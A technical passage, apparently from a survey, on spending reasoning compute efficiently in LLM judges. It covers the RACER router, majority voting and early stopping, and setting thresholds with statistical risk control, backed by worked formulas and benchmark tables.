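A router trained on chat comparisons may later receive mostly mathematics. Its estimates of the benefit could then be wrong, or reasoning could cost much more than it did in training. RACER prepares for this by optimizing against the worst mix of data within a set distance of the training mix:

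$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde{\rho}}\ \text{Accuracy}_{\tilde{\rho}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\tilde{\rho}}\ \text{Cost}_{\tilde{\rho}}(\pi) \le C$$

Here $\tilde{\rho}$ is any mix whose KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the training data is at most $\delta$. The worst mix for accuracy may not be the worst for cost, so the method handles the two separately.

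No new data is necessary, because the program can imitate a worse mix by giving some training items more weight. Let $s_i$ be the correctness of the verdict under the router's choice, $c_i$ its cost, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{c}$ the averages. The weights are proportional to:

$$w_i^{\text{acc}} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\bar{s} - s_i}{\tau_R}\right), \qquad w_i^{\text{cost}} \propto \exp\left(\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\tau_C}\right)$$

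The first weight makes a wrong verdict count more than a right one, by a factor of about 2.7 when $\tau_R = 1$ and 7.4 when $\tau_R = 0.5$. The second weight makes high-cost items count more, which raises the estimated average cost, so the router assigns less reasoning. If $\tau_C$ were 5, an item with a cost of 10 would count about four times as much as one with a cost of 3.

Two experiments with Qwen3-4B tested each weight under a budget of 2. In the first, reasoning used 11.2 times as much compute as a quick verdict on the training items and 4.7 times as much on the test items. Every router stayed within the budget, and emphasizing mistakes gave the highest accuracy. In the second, the training ratio was only 3.4, so reasoning took relatively more compute on the same test items than it had in training. Emphasizing items that needed more compute kept the router within the budget but gave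 lower accuracy than the other versions.

The operator therefore has to guess which way the data will shift. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger protection for accuracy if the new items will take less compute to judge, and stronger protection against high compute use if they will take more. They switched off the cost weights in their main benchmark tests, so those results don't show how well the full method works.

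### Results against random routing

For the main tests, each judge decided 40,000 comparisons both with and without reasoning, half on general preferences and half on mathematics and code. On new items from the same sources, RACER did as well as always reasoning, and often better, at about half the cost. On the three held-out benchmarks, it consistently beat random routing.

Random routing turns reasoning on for the same share of items as the trained router but picks them at random. Comparing the two shows whether the trained router picks items well or just turns reasoning on often. Xu and colleagues used random selection to test their gate in the same way.

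The clearest figures come from an additional test that used Llama-3.1-8B for quick verdicts and a reasoning model derived from it for the rest:

| Budget | RACER accuracy | RACER cost | Random accuracy | Random cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasoning | 67.3% | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 79.4% | 2.05 | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| 2.5 | 80.4% | 2.45 | 75.0% | 2.88 |
| 3.0 | 80.9% | 2.89 | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| 3.5 | 80.8% | 3.20 | 77.0% | 3.39 |
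| Always reasoning | 79.9% | 4.12 | – | – |

Random routing cost more at every budget even though it used reasoning equally often, so RACER must have tended to choose reasoning for items with shorter traces. Comparing the two at equal shares of reasoning therefore understates RACER's advantage. At a cost of 2.05, random routing would score about 71.6%, almost 8 points below RACER.

At the larger budgets, RACER also beat reasoning on every item by up to one point. This can happen only if reasoning would have spoiled more verdicts than it corrected on the items where the router withheld it. But the verdicts with and without reasoning came from separately trained models, so some of the spoiled verdicts may be due to differences in training rather than longer thinking.

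Random routing is a fairly weak baseline. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used a probe of a solver's internal signals to decide which 10% of school mathematics problems should get extra attempts. With equal compute, the probe beat random routing by 2.2 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 points with Gemma 3 12B. But with Gemma, routing by the model's own judgment of its answers did just as well as the probe.

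A rule that sends mathematics and code to reasoning would be a harder baseline for RACER. Those two domains make up 48% of RewardBench and half of the router's training data, and they are where reasoning helped most. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods for routing items between models. The leading methods performed about as well as each other, and close to a rule that assigned each dataset to its best model. They suggest that much of the gain comes from telling domains apart. Several methods couldn't beat the best single model used for everything. An operator who already knows each item's domain should try a fixed rule before training a router.

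### A margin of about one point over other routers

Zhang and colleagues also compared RACER with three existing routers at a budget of 4. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out benchmarks, with the actual cost in brackets.

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2% (3.6) | 71.6% (3.4) | 69.4% (3.8) | 71.3% (2.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% (3.4) | 84.3% (2.7) | 84.7% (3.4) | 84.1% (2.5) |
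| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% (3.9) | 88.9% (3.4) | 88.2% (4.1) | 86.8% (2.6) |

RACER led the next-best router by 0.6, 1.1 and 1.1 points, but the two used equal compute only with the 4-billion-parameter judge. With the largest judge, RACER used 0.5 more compute than M-IRT. Going by that judge's overall figures, using the extra compute to reason about random items would add about half a point. The other routers might have narrowed the gap by using more of their budget.

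The table also leaves out results for always reasoning. If the overall figures for the three judges cover the same items, which isn't certain, RACER beat always reasoning with the largest judge and nearly matched it with the middle one, but fell about 6 points short with the smallest. That judge's reasoning uses up the budget so quickly that a budget of 4 allows it on only about a sixth of the items.

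### Asking the judge whether it needs to think

An option that takes fewer resources is to let the judge decide for itself when to reason. Zhang and colleagues asked each Qwen3 judge, with reasoning off, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the comparison needed careful thought. The answer was yes at least 99.5% of the time, so this was almost the same as always reasoning.

The wording may be partly to blame, because it gives a model little reason to choose the less careful option. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with models that solve problems rather than judge answers. Its prompt described simple, medium and complex problems and offered a different mode for each. Qwen3.5-9B sent about 60% of MATH-500 problems to the non-thinking mode. Across five benchmarks, it scored 44.1%, compared with 40.9% when always thinking, and used 13% fewer tokens. Always thinking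 was a weak baseline, however, since never thinking scored 42.4% with a third of the tokens.

Reinforcement learning then cut the solver's token use by 65% compared with the untrained router, while accuracy stayed within a point or two. No one has yet tried the three-way prompt on judges, but it would be easy to test before collecting training data.

### What a router needs and where it can fail

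The training data is the main expense. For each item, the operator needs a trusted label and two verdicts from the judge, one with reasoning and one without. Zhang and colleagues' main tests required 80,000 verdicts per judge. The data describes one judge with one prompt, so changing either may mean collecting new data.

Comparing one verdict from each mode is also an unreliable way to tell whether reasoning helps, because the modes sometimes disagree by chance. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) raises the same problem for routers that choose between models, and recommends sampling several responses to each item. In its tests on unfamiliar data, no router beat the best single model when cost didn't matter.

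*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reduces the need for paired data by training a router only on the result of the option it chose. On three unfamiliar tasks, this router averaged 66.1%, while two routers trained on the results of every option scored 44.6% and 52.5%. These routers chose which model would answer, so the method still needs to be tested on judges. It would also still need correct labels.

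A gate may do about as well without this training. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) compared the two approaches, using a committee of small programs as the cheap judge and a language model as the expensive one. A router trained on correct labels achieved almost the same balance of cost and accuracy as a gate that sent items to the language model when the committee was uncertain.

Reading the item also takes compute. RACER's router uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, which a separate 4-billion-parameter model produces from the question and both answers. The reported usage includes only the judge's tokens. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses a stricter rule that includes any extra model call needed for routing in the total. Producing an embedding takes much less compute than writing a long trace, but that compute matters more with a 1.7-billion-parameter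 judge, which is less than half the size of the embedding model.

RACER also offers only two choices, so an item that needs 500 tokens of reasoning gets either almost none or a full trace. Routers for models that solve problems already offer more choices. *R2-Router* chooses how long an answer should be as well as which model writes it, and *RADAR* (Fernandez, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) chooses among combinations of model size and reasoning budget. A judge's router could also choose among several budgets, but training it would require a verdict at each one.

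The most worrying failure is withholding reasoning from a hard item, and routers are weakest on such items. *VL-RouterBench* (2025) tested routers with models that answer questions about images. The best routers beat random choice overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply on questions that few models could answer.

Protection against high costs can make this worse for a judge. Hard items tend to need long traces, so the cost weights exaggerate them and the router learns to avoid reasoning on them. If the operator's data then shifts towards difficult mathematics, the router may stay within budget by skipping reasoning on the items where it would have corrected the most mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against too large a shift makes the router overly cautious. An operator who can tolerate occasionally going over budget should therefore leave the cost weights off and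 monitor spending instead.

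## Voting across several short runs

A router, a confidence gate and a stopping rule control how much reasoning goes into a single run. An operator can also split the same tokens among several short runs and return the verdict that most of them reach.

Voting can correct errors that occur in only a minority of runs. On the factor-of-7 item, a judge might overlook the second 7 in 49 once but count it correctly in the next two runs, so the majority would still choose A. Short runs also give the judge less opportunity to abandon a sound verdict. Most of the harmful flips that *When More Thinking Hurts* examined in a solver came from explicitly reconsidering a correct answer, and a 500-token run may end before that starts. But it may also end before the judge corrects a mistake, so each short run can be less accurate than a long one, and voting has to offset that loss of accuracy.

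Voting works only if the runs differ. A judge with deterministic decoding writes the same trace every time, so the operator has to turn on random sampling. The runs can go in parallel, so the wait is only as long as the slowest run. However, the judge has to process the prompt in every run, so voting takes a lot of computation when inputs are long, such as the computer-task recordings in *OSWorld-Pro*.

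### When a majority beats a single run

Suppose each run gives the right verdict on an item with probability $p$, and an error in one run doesn't make an error in another more likely. With an odd number of runs $k$, the majority is right with probability:

$$P_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

For three runs, this is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, and the gain over a single run is:

$$P_3(p) - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

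The gain is positive only if $p$ is above one half. It is largest at about 0.79, where three votes add almost 10 percentage points. Below one half, voting lowers accuracy because the judge is usually wrong.

A good average can hide items like that. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on 80% of its items and 40% of the time on the rest. One run gives:

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.760$$

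Three votes give:

$$0.8 \times 0.939 + 0.2 \times 0.352 = 0.822$$

Average accuracy rises from 76.0% to 82.2%, while accuracy on the hard group falls from 40.0% to 35.2%. More votes widen the gap:

| Votes | Easy items (80%) | Hard items (20%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 84.2% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 84.9% |
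| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 83.5% |

Average accuracy peaks at nine votes and then falls towards 80%, where the judge gets every easy item right and every hard one wrong. An operator who looked only at the average would choose nine votes and lose a third of the correct verdicts on the hard items.

A fair comparison between voting and a single long run gives both the same number of tokens. If the long run is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three runs a third as long can match it only if each short run is right about 80.4% of the time. This assumes every item is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the short runs have to be even more accurate.

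### Sixteen votes from a reasoning judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested both ways of spending more tokens on the same judges. The parallel method sampled 5 or 16 verdicts per comparison and took the majority. The tests included PandaLM, a set of comparisons that people wrote and labelled, and the right-and-wrong answer pairs from PPE.

| Test | Votes | 7B, one run | 7B, majority | 32B, one run | 32B, majority |
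|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2% | 84.8% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| PandaLM | 16 | 72.9% | 75.9% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| PPE pairs | 5 | 70.3% | 72.4% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| Choosing the best of 32 answers | 5 | 66.8% | 68.2% | 77.4% | 79.7% |

Voting helped in every row, but far less than the formula would suggest from the averages alone. If the smaller judge had a 70.3% chance of being right on every PPE pair, five votes would have raised its accuracy to 84.1%, but they raised it only to 72.4%. The judge must be nearly always right on many pairs and usually wrong on many others, so repeating the question rarely improves the result.

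The difference matters when the alternative to voting is one longer run. Li and Wagle's decision model scored 84.8% with 512 tokens and 91.8% with 2,048. The formula predicts 93.8% for three 512-token runs, which would make voting the better choice. With a gain of two or three points, like those in the table, three runs would reach only about 87%.

Voting also recovered little of the accuracy lost through reasoning. Compared with judges trained to give verdicts directly, the smaller judge had lost almost five points on RewardBench's safety items, and 16 votes recovered only 0.6. The larger one had lost four points on difficult chat comparisons and recovered 0.3. Reasoning seems to have led these judges to the same wrong verdicts across runs, since 16 votes should have removed most of the losses if they had come mainly from random errors.

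For the sequential method, the researchers capped the thinking at a series of limits and allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The paper shows that both methods can help, but it doesn't compare them at equal total tokens. Because 16 votes use about 16 times as many tokens as one run, the results don't show which method is the better use of a given budget.

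Another of the paper's experiments suggests that repeating a comparison isn't always the best use of extra runs. The judges had to pick the best of eight solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. A knockout tournament with eight votes on each of its seven comparisons took 56 runs, and the smaller judge picked a correct solution 88.7% of the time. A round robin compared every pair of solutions once, which took 28 runs, and ranked the solutions by Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players). With this method, the same judge picked a correct solution 88.5% of the time. The larger judge's accuracy was 90.4% with the tournament and 90.3% with the round robin.

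The paper also reports scores for DeepSeek-GRM, another judge that writes out its reasoning. With 27 billion parameters and 32 votes, it scored 63.6% on the PPE pairs, or 65.0% when a second model, MetaRM, guided the vote. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model scored 70.3%. There is no single-run score for DeepSeek-GRM on this test, so the benefit of its 32 votes is unknown, but they were not enough to match the smaller judge's single run.

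### Breadth and depth in one trace

A judge can also use extra tokens to cover more criteria or to check the answer more thoroughly. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter judges to do one or the other.

To make the breadth examples, the larger model DeepSeek-V3 judged each comparison at least twice. The researchers then merged the criteria from the separate runs into one list, took the majority verdict on each criterion and dropped the rarest criteria. For the depth examples, DeepSeek-V3 solved the user's task first and used its solution to reassess no more than about three criteria. The experiment compares breadth and depth at similar lengths, with the breadth judge averaging 824 tokens and the depth judge 702. It does not test voting, because each trained judge wrote only one trace per comparison.

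The table gives accuracy on preference tasks, such as chat, and correctness tasks, such as mathematics and code. A third judge learned from ordinary, unstructured explanations, and a fourth learned from breadth examples for preference tasks and depth examples for correctness tasks.

| Training | Reasoning style | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Unstructured | 68.2% | 72.2% |
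| Examples only | Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Examples only | Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Examples only | Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | Unstructured | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| With reinforcement learning | Breadth | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | Depth | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | Mixed | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the results supported the conclusion by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that breadth suits judgments of preference and depth suits judgments of correctness. Afterwards, the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preference and led by 6.2 points on correctness. The breadth judge even scored 4.9 points lower on correctness than the judge trained on unstructured explanations.

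In one of the paper's cases, two answers disagreed about which of several chemical reactions was most likely to occur. The breadth judge preferred the wrong answer because that answer discussed all the options and gave more detail. The depth judge worked out the reaction for itself and found the mistake. More criteria don't help with a question like this if none of them requires the judge to check the chemistry.

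The mixed judge did best on both kinds of item. During reinforcement learning, it was rewarded only for its final verdict, yet the share of its traces that used the intended style for the item rose from 73% to 95%. An operator with both kinds of item might get a similar benefit by using a different prompt for each kind, though this still needs testing.

A closer parallel to voting comes from how the training data was prepared. DeepSeek-V3's single explanations reached the right verdict 87.1% of the time. Merging separate explanations raised this to 90.2%, while solving the task first raised it to 88.5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count both methods as about two passes of reasoning. This favours combining runs, but the two figures may cover different items, because the final data used merged explanations for judging preference and solving first for judging correctness.

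### A speech judge that did best with three votes

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of votes in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, decides whether a speech recognizer's transcript means the same as a reference transcript. In each round, it sees the two transcripts in both orders, and the round counts as a match only if the judge finds the same meaning both times. The final verdict is the majority result across rounds.

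The researchers compared the judge with human ratings of 120 utterances in English, Mandarin and a mixture of the two. The correlation was 0.8543 with one round and 0.8628 with three. Five rounds did worse than three overall but best on the English utterances, and seven brought no further benefit.

A peak like this can be real, as the example with easy and hard items shows, but the gain from the two extra rounds was only 0.0085, about a third of the typical variation between repeated runs on any one of the three language sets. The result supports using a few votes rather than many, but it is weak evidence that three is the best number.

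The two-order rule, which counts a round as a match only if both calls report one, also changes when voting helps. If each call independently recognizes a true match with probability $p$, a round recognizes it with probability $p^2$, which exceeds one half only if $p$ is above about 0.71. With $p = 0.7$, a round recognizes a true match 49% of the time, and extra rounds make the judge slightly worse at recognizing matches. On true mismatches, a round is wrong only if both calls miss the difference. The rule therefore makes the judge stricter, and an operator who copies it should check accuracy on matches and mismatches separately.

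### Errors that more votes can't remove

Suppose a judge is so biased toward long answers that, on a certain pair, it picks the longer and worse one in 95% of runs. A single run is right 5% of the time, but a majority vote of three runs is right only 0.7% of the time. The vote also looks convincing, because all three runs choose the same wrong answer 86% of the time.

Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. An ensemble of Laddha and colleagues' small judges gained just 0.06 points. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, judges without reasoning still did worse than judges with it, even when several of their samples were combined.

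Some problems need a new idea rather than another attempt, and the best evidence comes from a solver. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter solver reason for up to 16,000 tokens, summarize its progress in a paragraph or two, discard the trace and continue from the summary. After they trained it to do this, its accuracy on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition rose from 40% with a total budget of 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000.

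They also collected harder problems that the original solver had failed in all 256 independent attempts, so a vote among those attempts would have scored zero. With repeated summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the original solver solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained solver solved nearly 35%.

The total number of tokens probably doesn't explain this. The original solver rarely wrote more than 16,000 tokens in one trace, so 256 attempts would have used at most about 4.1 million, which is also the limit for 16 attempts of 256,000. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because some of the 256 failures must have been bad luck. A right answer among the 16 attempts also still has to be picked out.

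A judge choosing between two answers can prefer the wrong one in most of its runs. If a judge without reasoning nearly always overlooks the second factor of 7 in 49, a majority vote over three short runs will repeat the mistake. A single run long enough to count the factors has a better chance of choosing the right answer.

Wu and colleagues also found that rounds of reasoning can be too short. Cutting them from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens left accuracy unchanged, even though about a fifth of the traces were incomplete. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half were incomplete and accuracy fell substantially. A judge's runs can probably be too short as well, because a run that ends before the judge has checked anything is little more than a quick verdict.

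Separate runs can still be useful on hard problems if the model reads them instead of only counting their answers. The untrained solver scored 56.7% on the HMMT problems with repeated summaries. With Recursive Self-Aggregation, which writes several traces in parallel and repeatedly combines them, it scored 66.3%, and the trained solver using both methods reached 75.4%. These scores show that breadth and depth can work together, but they don't show whether one is more efficient, because the methods may not have used the same number of tokens.

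Other methods for solvers sample several runs and favour the shortest. Comparing runs on the same item keeps difficulty fixed, but a judge's shortest run may be the one where it skipped the calculation. Before using such a rule, an operator can run the judge several times on each of a set of labelled items and check whether the shortest run is right more often than the others.

### Stopping once the remaining votes can't matter

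Many votes are over before the last run. If a judge has returned $n_A$ verdicts for A and $n_B$ for B out of a planned $k$, the program can stop as soon as:

$$|n_A - n_B| > k - n_A - n_B$$

The program can stop voting early once the leading verdict is ahead by more than the number of votes still to come. With five planned votes, it stops after three if they all agree and after four if they split 3 to 1. Otherwise it needs the fifth. Because the runs are separate, agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among repeated verdicts read from one reasoning trace.

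With $q = 1 - p$, the probability of stopping after each call is:

| Stops after | Probability | Easy items ($p$ = 0.85) | Hard items ($p$ = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls | $p^3 + q^3$ | 61.8% | 28.0% |
| 4 calls | $3pq(p^2 + q^2)$ | 28.5% | 37.4% |
| 5 calls | $6p^2q^2$ | 9.8% | 34.6% |
| Average calls | | 3.48 | 4.07 |

If 80% of items are easy, the rule uses an average of 3.60 calls instead of five, or 28% fewer. It always returns the verdict that all five votes would have given, but it takes longer because the program has to see each verdict before deciding whether to ask for another. Running the first three calls together and adding the last two only if those three disagree raises the average to 3.90 calls but never takes more than two rounds.

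A statistical bound can stop the vote sooner by accepting a small chance that later votes would have changed the result. If both verdicts are equally likely at the start and each run is right with probability $p$, then a verdict that leads by $d$ votes is right with probability:

$$\frac{p^d}{p^d + q^d}$$

With $p = 0.85$, a two-vote lead gives 97% confidence, so an operator who wants 95% can stop there. The next table compares the rules on the same mixture of easy and hard items.

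| Rule | Average calls | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.00 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| Three votes, stopping when two agree | 2.30 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 82.2% |
| First verdict to lead by two | 2.92 | 97.0% | 30.8% | 83.7% |
| Five votes, stopping when three agree | 3.60 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 84.2% |

The lead-of-two rule gets most of the benefit of five votes with fewer calls, though it needs a maximum number of runs in case the verdicts keep alternating. But the 97% figure holds only if the assumption behind it does. On the hard items, where each run is right 40% of the time, a verdict that leads by two is right only 31% of the time.

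Both kinds of rule also use the fewest runs on a judge's most consistent errors. On the pair where the judge prefers the longer answer in 95% of runs, the program will usually stop after three identical wrong verdicts. Early agreement is a good reason to stop, but it isn't evidence that the judge is unbiased.

### Giving uncertain items more calls

When the judge gives scores instead of choosing between answers, the operator can average several runs and give more of them to the items whose scores vary most. If the score of item $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the judge scores it $n_i$ times, the variance of its average is $\sigma_i^2 / n_i$. For a fixed total number of calls, the sum of these variances is smallest when:

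$$n_i \propto \sigma_i$$

Suppose one answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, another's has 2 points, and the operator has ten calls to divide between them. Five calls for each answer give a total variance of $0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85$. Two calls for the first and eight for the second give $0.125 + 0.50 = 0.625$, about a quarter less. If the operator cares most about the least certain score, the calls should instead be proportional to each score's variance, $\sigma_i^2$, which gives the second answer an even larger share.

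The operator has to estimate $\sigma_i$ from the first few runs. Two identical scores would give an estimated standard deviation of zero, so every item needs a minimum number of calls before the program starts to favour some over others. Repeated scoring reduces only random variation, so if a judge gives long answers two extra points every time, their scores will have low variance but the average will still be wrong.

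The same approach doesn't carry over directly to verdicts of A or B, because their variance, $p(1-p)$, is highest at $p = 0.5$, where extra votes add no accuracy. A judge that keeps splitting its votes evenly may be close to guessing, and a longer run or a stronger judge is then more likely to help than another short run.

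## Setting thresholds and checking the loss on hard items

Every control has a number that the operator must set, such as a token limit, a confidence threshold or the lead at which voting stops. As with a fixed budget, the operator should choose this number using one set of items and test it on a different set.

### From labelled items to a frozen setting

The same procedure works for any of the controls:

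1. Split the labelled items into a selection set and a test set, keeping all the answers to one question together. A control with a trained part, such as a router, needs a third set for training.
2. Write down the largest acceptable loss before looking at any results.
3. Try the candidate settings on the selection set and pick the cheapest one that meets the target.
4. Freeze the threshold, the judge's version, the prompt and the sampling settings.
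5. Run the frozen setup once on the test set. If it fails, collect new test items before trying another setting, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.
6. Repeat the procedure whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of item changes.

The researchers who used Jev as a first judge tested their gate in this way.

### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose a confidence gate accepts 300 quick verdicts from the test set and all 300 are right. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate is probably higher. If the true rate were $u$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-u)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

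$$(1-u)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The operator can therefore claim an error rate below 1%, but not a rate of zero. A few errors raise the bound quickly:

| Errors among 300 accepted verdicts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

Risk control means choosing the setting that uses the least compute among those whose upper bound, not just the observed rate, is below the target. This can take a lot of labelled data. At the acceptance rates in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, collecting 300 accepted verdicts would take about 650 RewardBench items or 3,600 JudgeBench items.

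### Which errors to count

Counting every wrong verdict that the gate accepts can make a target impossible to reach, because the judge might have been wrong on some of those items however long it reasoned. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) counts only lost answers, which full reasoning gets right and the control gets wrong. Of the verdicts that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*'s gate accepted, 3.8% were wrong, but only 1.1% were lost in this sense.

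The share of all items lost in this way also limits the fall in accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{control}} = \text{share lost} - \text{share gained} \le \text{share lost}$$

An item is gained when the control keeps a correct verdict that full reasoning would have spoiled. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the stopping rule lost 3.6% of them, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because gains offset most of the losses. A limit on lost verdicts ignores these gains, so it is cautious. An operator who cares only about average accuracy can instead use the paired test for choosing a budget.

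### Why trying many thresholds breaks the guarantee

A gate with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of making no errors on 300 accepted verdicts. That is an acceptable risk for one gate. But if an operator tries 20 such gates, each on its own 300 verdicts, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 0.63$$

The operator would then probably deploy a gate because of a lucky result. Gates tested on the same items tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower than 63% but could still be well above 5%.

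The simplest remedy is to test only the chosen gate on new items. An operator with too few items for that can instead test each of the 20 gates more strictly, allowing a 0.25% chance of passing by luck rather than 5%. For a 1% target, this raises the number of error-free verdicts needed from 299 to 597.

Fixed-sequence testing wastes less data. Before seeing any labels, the operator lists the thresholds from most to least cautious, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% allowance, because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one on the list passes by luck. The table shows invented results for 1,000 items and a target of at most 2% lost.

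| Confidence threshold | Items escalated | Verdicts lost | Observed loss | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 58% | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 50% | 11 | 1.1% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 38% | 17 | 1.7% | 2.5% | Fail |
| 0.80 | 24% | 29 | 2.9% | – | Not tested |

The operator deploys the threshold of 0.95. Based on the observed loss alone, the operator would have chosen 0.90, which may well lose more than 2% in use. The method suits losses counted over all items. If the operator counted errors only among accepted verdicts, the most cautious threshold might accept too few verdicts to pass the test, and testing would end at the first step.

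### Risk control on solvers

The two main studies of risk control for reasoning length tested models that solve problems, so the savings they found may not carry over to judges. Their statistical methods still apply, because they need only a record of which items each setting got wrong.

In *Conformal Thinking* (published at ICML as *Compute When Worth It*), Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for stopping a trace. They tested four open models, one of which also reads images, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and visual mathematics. In the main check, they set thresholds for Qwen3-8B on 50 AIME problems, measured the errors on the rest, and repeated this with 40 random splits. Many splits exceeded the target error rate when they chose thresholds by the observed error rate, but the error rate stayed below the target when they used an upper bound instead. As expected,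 the bound made more difference when they set the threshold on fewer problems, because a small sample is more likely to show a low error rate by luck.

Their method has a second threshold, which ends a trace when the model's confidence isn't rising fast enough. This saves tokens on problems the solver would never have solved. When three quarters of the problems were of this kind, a rule that stopped only at high confidence let many traces run to the maximum length, and adding the second threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues counted abandoned problems as wrong, but a judge's operator would have to decide what to do with abandoned items. Sending them to a stronger judge or a person seems the natural choice.

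Dong and colleagues tested whether a learned stopping rule saves more tokens than a fixed budget when both must meet the same target. They ran two Qwen3 models and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The learned rule was a small classifier that used the provisional answers, their probabilities and words such as "wait". The table shows the tokens saved when each method could lose at most 5% of the questions.

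| Questions | Fixed budget | Learned rule | Cheaper one, chosen on calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (Qwen3-32B) | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects (Qwen3-32B) | 33.4% | 19.2% | 32.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science (Qwen3-32B) | 4.7% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% | 23.7% |

Neither method was always better, and using the calibration data to choose between them gave the best average. This approach did badly on GPQA-Diamond because there were only 99 calibration questions. Testing two methods halved the chance of passing by luck that was allowed in each test, so a threshold that could have passed with one question lost could now pass only if none were lost.

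Simple rules based on one signal, such as confidence or repeated agreement, did worse. Even with four such rules to choose from, the chosen rule saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high when the answer is wrong, it can meet a 5% target only with a very strict threshold, which rarely stops the reasoning early. An operator should therefore test a plain token limit before building a stopping rule.

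The token savings also depend on the statistical test. With fixed-sequence testing and an exact calculation like the one for 300 verdicts, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens. A stricter test for every threshold reduced the saving to 13.8%, and a cruder formula for the bound reduced it to 0.9%.

### Recalibrating for new items

An upper bound holds only if future items resemble the ones used to calculate it. Dong and colleagues took settings chosen on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another, in 44 combinations. The fixed budget and the learned rule each lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of the 44, though not always the same 18. Most failures came from moving a setting to questions that needed longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, a budget set on school word problems lost 22.6% of the questions in MATH-500. Settings moved to questions that needed shorter traces were usually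 safe but saved far fewer tokens than they could have.

Resetting the thresholds on the new questions brought the average loss back below 5% in all 44 cases. This takes at least 59 labelled items, because even 58 items without a single loss aren't enough to show that the 5% target is met. With 25 or 50 items, no early stop could pass.

Wang and colleagues got better results when they moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA-Diamond, where the upper bound kept errors below the target. But the bound accounts only for the uncertainty of a small sample, not for a different kind of question, so an operator may not get the same result.

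Ordinary use doesn't show when a threshold has stopped working well. A verdict that is wrong because the control limited the judge's reasoning looks like any other, and there is no fully reasoned verdict to compare it with. The operator has to label a random sample of recent items, let the judge reason fully about them, and count how many it gets right with full reasoning but wrong under the control.

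### How an average hides a loss on hard items

A control can pass all these tests and still do serious damage to a small group. Suppose 90% of items are easy and gain one point of accuracy, while the other 10% are hard and lose eight:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-8) = 0.1$$

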